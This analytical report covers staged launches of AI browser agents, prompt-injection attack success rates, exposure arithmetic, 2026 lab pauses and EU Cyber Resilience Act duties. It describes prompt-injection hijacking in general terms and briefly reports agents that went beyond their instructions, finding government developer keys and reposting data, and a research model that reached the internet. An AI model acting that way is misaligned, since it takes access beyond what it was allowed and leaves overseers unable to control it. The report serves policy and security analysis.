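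| Professional red teamers' attacks, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the best safeguards of November 2025 |
| Professional red teamers' attacks, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Professional red teamers' attacks, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Not stated | 0.3% |

The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 1.4% to 16.7% with what appear to be much the same safeguards, mainly because the attacks had improved. If a company had required a rate below 2% before widening access, the product would have passed in November and failed by a wide margin in 2026. A fixed limit is therefore useful only if the company keeps updating the test.

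Anthropic renewed its test, retiring one evaluation from the time of the pilot because no attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 even without the extra safeguards. Its safety guide also reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less than 0.08% of the time, but that figure comes from an internal test that combines techniques already known to work.

The 0.3% figure for Fable 5 includes only attacks that reached the model, and Anthropic's manual review found that the successful ones involved low-severity scenarios. These tests don't cover ordinary bugs, such as the missing click check that Manifold Security found in the extension.

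With general availability, Anthropic made automatic approval the default. A classifier, a separate model that sorts inputs into categories, compares each action with the user's request and blocks any action that doesn't match. Claude still asks before making purchases or sharing personal data, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. The extension is off by default for Enterprise customers.

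The company has handed many of the user's decisions to a classifier. That may well be an improvement, since someone who approves dozens of harmless clicks a day will probably stop reading the requests. But if an attack gets past both the model and the classifier, there may be nothing else to stop it.

### How Atlas, Mariner, Muse and Dots arrived

OpenAI launched Atlas only on the Mac, with an agent mode it described as experimental. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, open other applications or use saved passwords. It also had no access to the computer's files, which would have prevented the file theft that Zenity demonstrated in Comet.

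OpenAI had also tried out browser control before Atlas, in an earlier agent called Operator, which it released as a research preview. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI expanded on Operator's controls for ChatGPT Agent in July, three months before Atlas. Lessons from one stage can therefore benefit later products if someone passes them on.

Google first gave Project Mariner to trusted testers in December 2024, then opened it to US subscribers of its most expensive AI plan in May 2025.

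Meta's first release was much larger. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Muse was available to people aged 18 and over in the United States from its first day. Meta calls it an agent "Built for Everyone" in the full title of *Introducing Muse* (2026). Launching in one country postpones problems with foreign languages and laws, but it does little to limit how many people a security flaw could affect when that country has well over 200 million adults.

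Meta relied more on containment, giving each user's agent and data a dedicated virtual machine. This should stop a fault in one user's agent from spreading to another's. It does not protect the data inside the machine from an agent following an attacker's instructions. An outside researcher also found a way into a user's virtual machine within 19 days.

OpenAI announced dots, its always-on assistants, in *Introducing dots* on 29 September 2026. Dots can work on a task for weeks and suggest things unprompted. At first, individuals needed a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI tested dots with selected subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan in November and opened them to all Plus subscribers on 2 December.

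Security was not the main reason OpenAI gave for staging this release. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that only Pro subscribers had access because Dots needed a lot of computing power and a limited rollout would show how people used them. OpenAI said greater efficiency made the December expansion possible. Europeans waited longer because regulatory approval took extra time. Limiting access exposes fewer users to a flaw, whatever the reason for the limit, but a company that is short of computing power will lift the limit when it has more, whether or not the agent has become safer.

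Dots also gained new abilities as more people got access to them. Wallet became available to US Pro subscribers on 13 November and to US Plus subscribers on 2 December, in the same update that opened Dots to everyone on Plus. The Atlas agent of 2025 could not use saved passwords, but Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager. Even if the model never sees the passwords, a hijacked Dot could act inside the accounts they open.

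The two companies also chose opposite defaults for large businesses. Claude in Chrome stays off until an Enterprise administrator enables it, whereas OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists Dots as on by default for Enterprise. (Ortiz dates the change to 13 January, after a free trial.) Leaving the agent off by default adds another stage to the release, because each customer joins only after someone there decides to.

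### Access by capability

Some restrictions depend on what a model can do and who wants to use it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a sharp increase in hacking ability. Members of Project Glasswing got early access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

Outside evidence partly supports that decision. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public record in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. A criminal with a list of known flaws needs help exploiting them, so the first finding is enough to justify some caution.

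Anthropic later released its strongest models in two versions. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as launching together on 1 September.

The split is clearest in the current pair, which Anthropic describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Later that month the company paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

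OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, to a restricted group first. AFP's *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that selected customers got it in early September.

Vetting a model's users helps keep them from misusing it, but does little to protect them from attack. Suppose a hospital passes every check and receives Mythos for biomedical research. If it connects the model to its email, a stranger who was never vetted can still send a message with hidden instructions for the model.

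Misuse filters have the same gap, because they are designed to catch requests to write malware or make a pathogen, while an injection may only tell the agent to forward an email. In Anthropic's browser tests, the general-use Fable 5 was the only model in the latest group to fall to any attack, at a rate of 0.3%, while no attack succeeded against Mythos 5. The difference is too small to show that Fable is weaker, but its extra safeguards against misuse evidently gave it no advantage.

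Restricted access can help an agent's users indirectly. If Glasswing's members repair their browsers and servers first, an attacker has fewer ordinary bugs to combine with a prompt injection. Restricted access also keeps the strongest tools away from outside attackers for a while, including those targeting a newly launched agent.

### Counting exposed user-days

A small first stage can reduce users' total exposure to a flaw, even if the flaw takes longer to find. Exposure can be measured in user-days, where one user-day is one person using a vulnerable agent for one day. Suppose a 1,000-user pilot takes 20 days to reveal a flaw and the company takes 10 days to fix it. The total exposure is 30,000 user-days. A launch to a million people might reveal the same flaw in one day, but with a 10-day fix the exposure would be 11 million user-days.

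| Release | Days to discovery | Days to fix | User-days exposed | User-days if the company switches the feature off at discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with 1,000 users | 20 | 10 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Launch to 1,000,000 users | 1 | 10 | 11,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The pilot reduces exposure about 370-fold, even though it takes 20 times as long to reveal the flaw. In the large launch, 10 million of the 11 million user-days of exposure come from waiting for the fix, so a remote off switch would remove most of the exposure. Companies may hesitate to use one, because a million customers would lose the agent for ten days. An off switch also works poorly against prompt injection in general, which has no complete fix.

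The size of each expansion also affects how much exposure a flaw can cause. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's pilot, any flaw in Claude in Chrome could have caused at most 21,000 user-days of exposure. Over the next 13 days, with 10,000 users, the maximum was 130,000.

User-days measure the opportunity for harm, but actual harm also depends on whether anyone attacks. Criminals have little reason to target 1,000 people scattered across the web, so the pilot's 30,000 user-days were probably safer, on average, than the 11 million.

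### Pilots that nobody attacks

The main objection to small pilots is that if nobody attacks the agent, the pilot may end without revealing a flaw, which will then reach the full audience. OpenClaw's takeover flaw took 63 days to surface while the product had few users. The first known outside report of a serious flaw in Claude in Chrome came no earlier than October 2025, after everyone on the waitlist had access.

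The calculation above also favors the pilot by assuming that each pilot user is 50 times as likely as an ordinary user to expose the flaw on a given day. The pilot reveals the flaw after 20,000 user-days, while the large launch needs a million. If pilot users were only as likely as ordinary users to expose it, a 30-day pilot would have about a 3% chance of revealing the flaw.

Let p be the chance that a 30-day pilot reveals the flaw. If it doesn't, the company launches to a million people and the flaw adds another 11 million user-days of exposure, so the expected exposure is 30,000 + (1 − p) × 11 million user-days. At p = 50% that is about 5.5 million. At 3% it is 10.7 million, which is hardly better than having no pilot.

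Pilots are better at revealing harm that needs no attacker than at revealing attacks, for which a company has to bring in the attackers itself. If 1,000 people each give the agent from the earlier example, which does something destructive once in 100,000 tasks, five tasks a day for 20 days, the pilot has a 63% chance of including at least one such incident. Looking for such harm fits Anthropic's stated purpose of learning how people really browse.

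Paid bounties are one way to do so. OpenAI rewards researchers who demonstrate a realistic prompt injection that could expose users' data. But a bounty helps during a pilot only if researchers can join it, and a waitlist that favours trusted customers may keep them out. A company could easily reserve some of the 1,000 places for security researchers.

Companies can also invite researchers directly. Anthropic has its own red team and enters outside competitions, and it found that human experts consistently beat automated systems at discovering creative attacks. Fifty researchers working full time through a 20-day pilot would put in 1,000 tester-days. In the discovery model used earlier, they would have a 92% chance of finding a flaw that takes an average of 400 tester-days to discover, regardless of how few criminals know about the pilot.

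A public competition can attract many people to test an agent without exposing customers to attacks. The 2025 contest that Zou and colleagues described used simulated tools, so a successful attack stole nothing real. Such a contest would test the model well but could miss bugs in the finished product, such as the undocumented setting in Muse's Mac app.

None of these measures fully reproduces the behavior of real criminals, who choose their own targets and don't report the flaws they find. Gradual expansion limits what they can do before the company notices them. Suppose a flaw surfaces only after a million user-days, and the company admits 1,000 people for 20 days, then 10,000 for another 20, then 100,000. The first two stages add up to 220,000 user-days, so the flaw surfaces about eight days into the third. If the fix takes 10 days, the total exposure is about two million user-days, compared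 with 11 million for a full launch, but most customers wait at least 58 days for the product.

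## Why companies launch early and when they hold back

A company that delays launching an agent starts losing revenue immediately, while the losses from an undiscovered flaw come later, if at all, and fall largely on users. This explains much of the pressure to launch early, though early launches aren't always bad for users.

### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. The argument depends on a patch having a fixed cost. Once engineers have written it, giving it to another customer costs practically nothing. A $1 million patch costs $10 per user for 100,000 users, but 10 cents per user for 10 million. A larger market therefore gives the firm more reason to release a buggier product early and patch it later.

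Arora and colleagues concluded that a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, so software firms do not necessarily release everything too soon.

A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows how a company can launch too early or hold back too long. Let B be the total value of having the product earlier and L the extra losses from its flaws. The company keeps a share a of the value and bears a share s of the losses. It launches early if aB > sL, but an early launch benefits society only if B > L.

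Suppose early access is worth $10 million and the flaws cost $20 million. A company that keeps 40% of the value and bears 10% of the losses gains $4 million and loses $2 million. It therefore launches, and society is $10 million worse off. Now suppose early access is worth $20 million and the flaws cost $10 million. A company that keeps 30% of the value and bears 70% of the losses would gain $6 million and lose $7 million, so it waits, even though launching would make society $10 million better off.

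How much of the loss from a flawed agent falls on the company that made it depends on whether buyers who expect trouble pay less, whether customers leave after an incident, and whether courts award damages. Agent makers probably bear a small share, because buyers can hardly demand a discount for a risk they cannot see. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of 30 agents.

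Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a competitor to their model in the working version of their paper. In that model, the firm whose product customers value more always enters earlier than a monopolist would, and its product has more bugs at first. Customers still get more value from it than from a monopolist's product, because they can use it sooner and the firm invests more in patching. Competition can therefore help users even though it lowers quality at launch, provided that the patches arrive and work.

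In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied vendors that shared a flaw and found evidence that competition affects how long a vendor takes to patch, both when the others with the flaw are direct rivals and when they sell in different markets. LayerX found a similar situation when it tested six browser agents, all of which had the same weakness. By LayerX's account, only one vendor fixed it, so competition evidently put little pressure on the others.

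### When a patch doesn't remove the flaw

The sell-first argument works well for an ordinary bug in an agent that runs on the company's servers, because one repair reaches every user. It works less well for software that people install themselves, such as OpenClaw, because many users don't install updates promptly. August, Dao and Kim give the example of WannaCry, ransomware that struck more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries in 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. They also cite a 2014 estimate that fewer than 29% of Windows systems stayed up to date.

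Hosting an agent should also make its vendor somewhat more careful. *Patching the Cloud*, which extends this line of research to hosted software, starts from the observation that a vendor bears more of the cost of defects when it runs the software itself than when its customers run it. But the vendor mostly bears its own costs, such as those of outages and repairs. If an agent forwards a customer's private files to a stranger, the customer still bears most of the damage.

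The assumption of a fixed cost does not hold for prompt injection. If a flaw causes $10,000 of losses a day and a patch removes it after 20 days, the total loss is $200,000. If the company can only retrain the model, and retraining halves the losses after 20 days, the total for the first year is about $1.9 million. The company may also have to pay for retraining again whenever attackers find a new wording.

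A patch also cannot recover files that an agent has already leaked to an attacker, though it can get a crashing program working again.

Longer testing may leave the agent just as open to injection, so the company does not necessarily need to spend more time on it. For this weakness, what the agent is allowed to do on launch day matters more than when it launches, which is the main decision in sell-first reasoning.

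### Rivals and safety rules

Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI could, on several conditions, lower the safeguards it requires in an area such as cybersecurity if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. High and Critical are the framework's two levels of dangerous capability.

The company must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to show that they are.

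The reasoning is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, a second model's refusal prevents less harm. The weakness is that the least careful developer determines how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and the rival at 50, the last condition would let OpenAI drop to 51. If the rival later fell to 30, OpenAI could drop to 31. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would stop it from following. The requirement to announce the change is the most useful protection, because outsiders would at least know about it.

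When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly.

The clause has little bearing on the flaws found in browser agents, because the framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

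In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited that decision when it organised a statement in November declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a pause in AI development. He considers it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

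In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley puts a version of this reasoning into numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and 60% when someone else does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping while others continue. The conclusion follows from the numbers, but any company can produce such numbers by rating itself above its rivals. The comparison also leaves out any effect that stopping might have on how the others behave.

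A company has less reason to delay an agent if people waiting for it would switch to a rival's agent with the same weakness. If 40% of them switch, the delay protects only the other 60%, while the company loses revenue from all of them. This argument fails if the rival's agent is safer, or if the company could use the delay to make its own agent safer than the rival's.

Direct evidence that a company changed an agent's launch date because of a rival is hard to find. Comet, the Claude in Chrome pilot and Atlas arrived within 15 weeks of one another in 2025, and OpenAI announced dots three weeks after Meta launched Muse. Competition could explain this timing, but so could several companies reaching the necessary model quality at about the same time. The shorter testing times reported at OpenAI in 2025 are better evidence of haste, though they were for models rather than agents.

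### What finders gain

The people who find flaws also have reasons to move quickly. A bounty programme usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, and only if the vendor accepts it as in scope. If the reward is $10,000 and the chances of being first and of being accepted are each 50%, a report is worth $2,500 on average.

A headline about a famous new product may well be valuable to a security firm, but it loses value quickly as the launch stops being news, so the firm does best to look for flaws on the first day. Criminals have more reason to wait, because a flaw becomes more valuable to them as more people use the agent. Some of the rush to find flaws in the first week therefore reflects publicity rather than danger, and researchers who publish early may expose a weakness before most criminals would have looked for it.

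A bounty gives the person who finds a flaw a reason to stay quiet until the vendor has shipped a fix. A vendor that closes the report as "intended behaviour" removes that reason, because it offers neither money nor a date for the fix. Mindgard and PromptArmor both published their findings before any fix, after Google and Anthropic had treated the risks as known. A vendor can gain some time to repair its agent by accepting reports.

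Relying on outsiders to find flaws also makes an early launch cheaper for the company. If testers cost $1,000 a day, 2,000 tester-days before launch cost $2 million, whatever the testers find. If outsiders do the same work after launch and make ten valid reports at $10,000 each, the company pays $100,000. It saves $1.9 million by leaving outsiders unpaid when they find nothing and users exposed to flaws in the meantime.

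### The pauses and delays of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic several times accepted delays for safety or security. The table shows what each decision held back.

| Decision | What prompted it | What it held back | Agent product delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The break-in at Hugging Face, and early signs that Astra had Critical hacking abilities | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | None announced |
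| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Training and internal use of the most capable models | None announced |
| OpenAI, announced 28 September | Concern about unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Any agent that would have used the model |
| Anthropic, November to January at least | A higher standard for security and alignment, with no incident behind it | Pretraining of the next model | None announced |
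| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Misuse filters below the company's standard | General release of new frontier models | Any agent that would have used them |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Further testing, and work on monitoring and controls | Full internal use of one frontier model | None announced |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both reasons for the August decision. The company paused partly because its own framework already required it to halt development of a model with Critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

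eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports the cost. Continuous monitoring needs about 20% more computing power than the monitored work alone. (eWeek describes this as a fifth of a cluster, but an extra 20% is a sixth of the total, and even that applies only if the company monitors everything.) If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the job stops, so false alarms cost training time too.

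The pause did not keep Astra off the market for long, since selected customers got it about three weeks after the announcement.

Accounts of the second pause differ on its cause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing these incidents.

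Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to the configuration error that gave a research model limited internet access. The dates support this explanation, because the pause began on 20 September and OpenAI disclosed the website incidents on 25 September. The incidents may still have affected how long the pause lasted. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

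KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* shows that the pause had also covered the company's own use of its most advanced systems. But OpenAI announced dots on 29 September, while the pause was still in force. The launch was compatible with the pause if dots ran on models that OpenAI had already released. Even so, OpenAI began selling an agent that works for weeks with a user's accounts while it considered its newest models too risky to train.

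The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case to a delayed agent launch, because the problem was how the model behaved when working by itself. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is much of what customers want from an agent, so OpenAI was giving up a selling point as well as losing time.

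The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when OpenAI had an obvious interest in appearing responsible. The timing doesn't make the concern less genuine, and Beaumont reports that the company's own researchers had raised it.

Limits on computing power make OpenAI's restraint harder to interpret. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because Astra was using so much capacity. Halting a training run can free computers for paying customers, so it may cost OpenAI less than it appears to. The same month, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, though Siddiqui notes that agreement could be difficult. Lehane also argued publicly for coordination,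 saying that individual labs' safety work is not enough and that they need shared standards for when to slow or stop.

### What Anthropic gave up

Some reports conflated Anthropic's November decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's release. But in the passages he quotes, Amodei treats the hold on general release separately and ties it to better misuse filters. The six-week delay applies to the pretraining of a model that does not yet exist, pretraining being the first and longest stage of training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that this delay leaves the company's current models available.

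Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, the delay gives up nearly half of a typical lead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who moved earlier. The transfers may prove the larger sacrifice, since the earlier ones were indefinite.

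Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that delaying a model for safety need not alarm shareholders, though one morning's price is weak evidence, especially after a weekend of rumours that the company had found ways to defeat encryption.

The forecasting group AI Futures Project thinks the delay will achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues while pretraining is delayed, so the next model can use better methods and recover most of the lost time. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is measuring how far the delay sets back Anthropic's schedule, while Lifland is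 measuring how much it benefits the world.

Lifland is more positive about Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. He estimates that if the company kept this up as AI took over more of its research, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

A commenter called Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym, questions the motive, asking whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out. RogerDearnaley answers that the company is also taking other steps, such as the staff transfers, that would be an expensive way to disguise a normal gap in the schedule.

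Amodei thinks restraint can be worthwhile. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top" and acknowledges that it works better when Anthropic is ahead, which also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its practices. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly because they want the job. In his view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

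The November decisions show that Anthropic can still pause alone, and has. But since it dropped its pause commitments, it decides case by case, and outsiders have no promise to hold it to. Amodei says the delay will continue if progress by January is unsatisfactory, but the company itself judges that progress.

The hold on general release has mixed effects for people who use agents. Better misuse filters do little against prompt injection. Meanwhile, agents must keep running on older models, which Anthropic's browser tests showed can be easier to hijack.

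## What laws and governments expect before and after launch

None of the main European or American rules for AI sets a binding minimum length of testing before launch. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. It states that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside tests of the largest models, but signing it is voluntary. Most of the rules concern large models and catastrophic harm, so a company whose agent leaks one person's inbox may not have broken any of them.

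The main exception is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a security law for software and connected devices of all kinds. From 11 December 2027 it will bar companies from selling products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities", which could be a problem for any agent open to prompt injection.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Duties before launch | Reporting after an incident | Maximum penalty | In force | Reaches agent products? |
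|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices | Risk assessment, no known exploitable vulnerabilities, conformity check | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Yes, if the user installs them |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (EU) | Model developers, with extra duties for the largest models | Documentation, plus adversarial testing for the largest models | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Only the model |
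| Code of practice (EU) | Developers that sign | Model evaluations, with 20 business days as a guide | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None of its own | Published July 2025 | Mainly the model |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (EU) | Systems for uses such as hiring or credit | Risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Delay to December 2027 and August 2028 backed by both lawmakers | Depends on the use |
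| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Makers of products, including software | None | None | Compensation to the victim | Products sold from 9 December 2026 | Yes |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models | Published safety framework and a report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Only the model |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of frontier models | Published safety framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 | Only the model |
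| Executive order (US) | Developers of "covered frontier models" | Voluntary government access, up to 30 days before release | None published | None | 2 June 2026 | Only the model |
| White House Accord (US) | Companies that signed | Safety teams and outside auditors | None published | None | Signed 29 September 2026 | Unclear |

The 30 days in the executive order is a ceiling on the government's early access, so it doesn't guarantee any particular amount of testing.

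### Which agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The CRA covers software that people obtain and run on their own devices. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which summarises the European Commission's final guidance from July 2026, this includes installed apps and browser extensions but generally not web applications that people reach only through a browser. By that test, Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Gemini CLI are the kind of software the law covers, but an agent that works entirely inside a website may not be. The CRA applies only to software supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so OpenClaw, which is free and open source, may fall outside it.

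Draft guidance from the European Commission in March 2026 treats remote software as part of a product if the maker designed it and the product needs it for one of its functions. Under that draft, a company can't take an installed agent's servers out of scope by calling them a separate service. The file theft in Cowork, which went through Anthropic's own servers, would have concerned the whole product.

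All ten agents compared earlier in this report launched years before the main rules take effect. Products already on sale by 11 December 2027 stay under the older law unless their makers substantially modify them. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, says a company generally places a given version of a program on the market only once. Further downloads of an unchanged version therefore shouldn't count as placing it on the market again.

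Agents rarely stay unchanged for long, however. Under the final guidance, even a security update can count as a substantial modification if it changes data flows or adds external connections in ways the original risk assessment did not foresee. Within four months of its pilot, Claude in Chrome could run scheduled tasks and be controlled from Anthropic's other products. Additions like these could well bring an older agent under the new rules.

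The CRA lets a company release unfinished software that does not comply, for a limited period, if the company offers it only for testing and a visible sign states that it does not comply. An extension piloted with 1,000 volunteers might qualify if it carried such a sign. Cowork would have had more trouble qualifying, because Anthropic offered its paid "research preview" for real work.

The CRA lists browsers among its "important" products, whose makers may assess their own work only if they follow an official standard that covers it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group drafting the browser standard agreed to leave out browsers with agent functions because the technology was too new to standardise. Unless that changes, the makers of Atlas and Comet would probably need an outside assessor before selling a substantially new version in 2028. This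 largely accidental requirement would be the closest thing in European law to compulsory outside testing of an agent.

No standard for AI agents fills the gap. The general CRA standards cover matters such as access control and encryption but not prompt injection, and most aren't due until 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main rules apply. A separate AI security standard is meant to cover prompt injection, but Nannini and colleagues found no formal coordination between the committees writing the AI and CRA standards.

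### Is prompt injection a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

The CRA defines a vulnerability broadly, as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. The law does not define "known", but the Commission's draft guidance interprets the word broadly. Under that draft, a company knows of a flaw if a public database lists it, a researcher has reported it privately, the company's own tests have found it, or reliable media have covered it prominently.

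The rule is fairly easy to apply to ordinary bugs and inherited flaws. Anthropic had confirmed by 30 October 2025 that data theft of the kind Rehberger reported was in scope, and it launched Cowork in January with the same vulnerability. If the rule had been in force, Anthropic would have struggled to argue that it didn't know. Google could lawfully have shipped Antigravity with the backdoor that Mindgard found the day after launch, if it really hadn't known about it beforehand.

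The EU's ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities is harder to apply to prompt injection. The ban applies only "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and where applicable, so it may not cover every agent open to such attacks. If it did, hardly any browser agent could be sold in Europe. OpenAI has publicly called prompt injection unsolved, and a developer that publishes an attack success rate above zero has recorded the weakness in its own tests. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes the law as requiring a sound process from manufacturers, since no complex software can be free of flaws.

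A narrower reading counts only specific attacks. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security, argues that the phrase gets "fuzzy" when the weakness is a probabilistic tendency rather than a fixed flaw in a line of code. Under the narrower reading, a company would fix each reported injection and then launch. Vulnerability databases also list each flaw separately. But the company could comply by blocking one wording of an attack while a slightly different one still worked. The word "susceptibility" also describes a general tendency rather well.

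On the reading that best fits the text, whether a vulnerability is exploitable depends on what an attacker could achieve in the particular product. Sorena AI's *CRA Known Exploitable Vulnerabilities at Launch FAQ* (2026) summarises the Commission's answers to common questions, which list existing protective controls among the factors to consider. Suppose two agents run on the same model, and both can be misled by instructions hidden in a web page. One has no credentials, and the other can read and send the user's email without asking. Such an injection may achieve almost nothing against the first agent, so its maker could reasonably conclude that the weakness is not exploitable there. The maker of the email agent would find that conclusion much harder to defend.

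Under this reading, a company complies mainly by limiting what the agent can do, and two more weeks of red teaming would not be enough to make an email agent lawful. Nobody can settle the question yet, because regulators cannot enforce the rule until December 2027.

Under the final guidance, cost, commercial strategy and the manufacturer's own appetite for risk are not sufficient grounds for leaving a known vulnerability in place, according to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026). Commercial strategy presumably includes keeping up with a rival's launch date.

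Lawyers and advisers disagree about whether a maker can launch a product with a flaw found just beforehand. Sorena AI infers that a maker cannot sell a product with a known, exploitable flaw, even if it plans to patch the flaw later. Freshfields reads the final guidance as more flexible, allowing the maker to weigh the danger against a genuine reason to delay the fix briefly, such as waiting for a slightly later release that would repair several flaws together. Freshfields' account is the better guide because it covers the later text, although the Commission had not formally adopted that text by September.

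A ban on *known* flaws could reward a company for testing less, since three days of testing will reveal fewer flaws than three months. The CRA partly guards against this by requiring a documented risk assessment, due diligence on outside components and regular tests while the product is supported. But it sets no required length for any of this work, so a regulator would have to judge whether a short review had been adequate.

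Mayoral-Vilches, who works for a robot security company, raises a different objection. Legal checks cover a product as it is on the day of sale, but AI tools can find a hidden flaw a week later for around $100 an attempt. A product could pass honestly and then become easy to attack without anyone changing it. He wants AI agents to test products continuously, and his company develops such agents. His argument leaves out prompt injection, but it still applies to AI agents, since Anthropic's November 2025 safeguards looked strong until better attackers tried them.

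### When the reporting clock starts

Since 11 September 2026, makers of products covered by the CRA have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the duty has begun. The duty also covers products that were already on sale.

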